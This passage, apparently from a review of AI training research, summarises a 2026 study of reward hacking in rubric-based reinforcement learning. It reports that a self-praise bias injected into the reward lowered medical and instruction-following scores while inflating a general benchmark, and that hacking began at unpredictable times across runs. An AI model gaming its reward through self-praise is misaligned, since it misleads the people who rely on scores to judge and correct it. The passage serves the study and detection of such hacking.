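Rubric-based rewards raise the same questions about judges and stopping times. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds known biases to the reward, such as a preference for self-praise. After training with that bias, the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, was 36.1, compared with 47.4 without it. In a separate experiment on following instructions, the same bias lowered the score on the targeted skill from 33.3 to 23.7 but raised the score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, from 8.5 to 10.5. A researcher who checked only Arena-Hard would have concluded that the biased reward was better. Hacking also began at widely different times across runs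 and did not appear in two settings, so a test with a fixed number of steps could catch one hack and end before another began.
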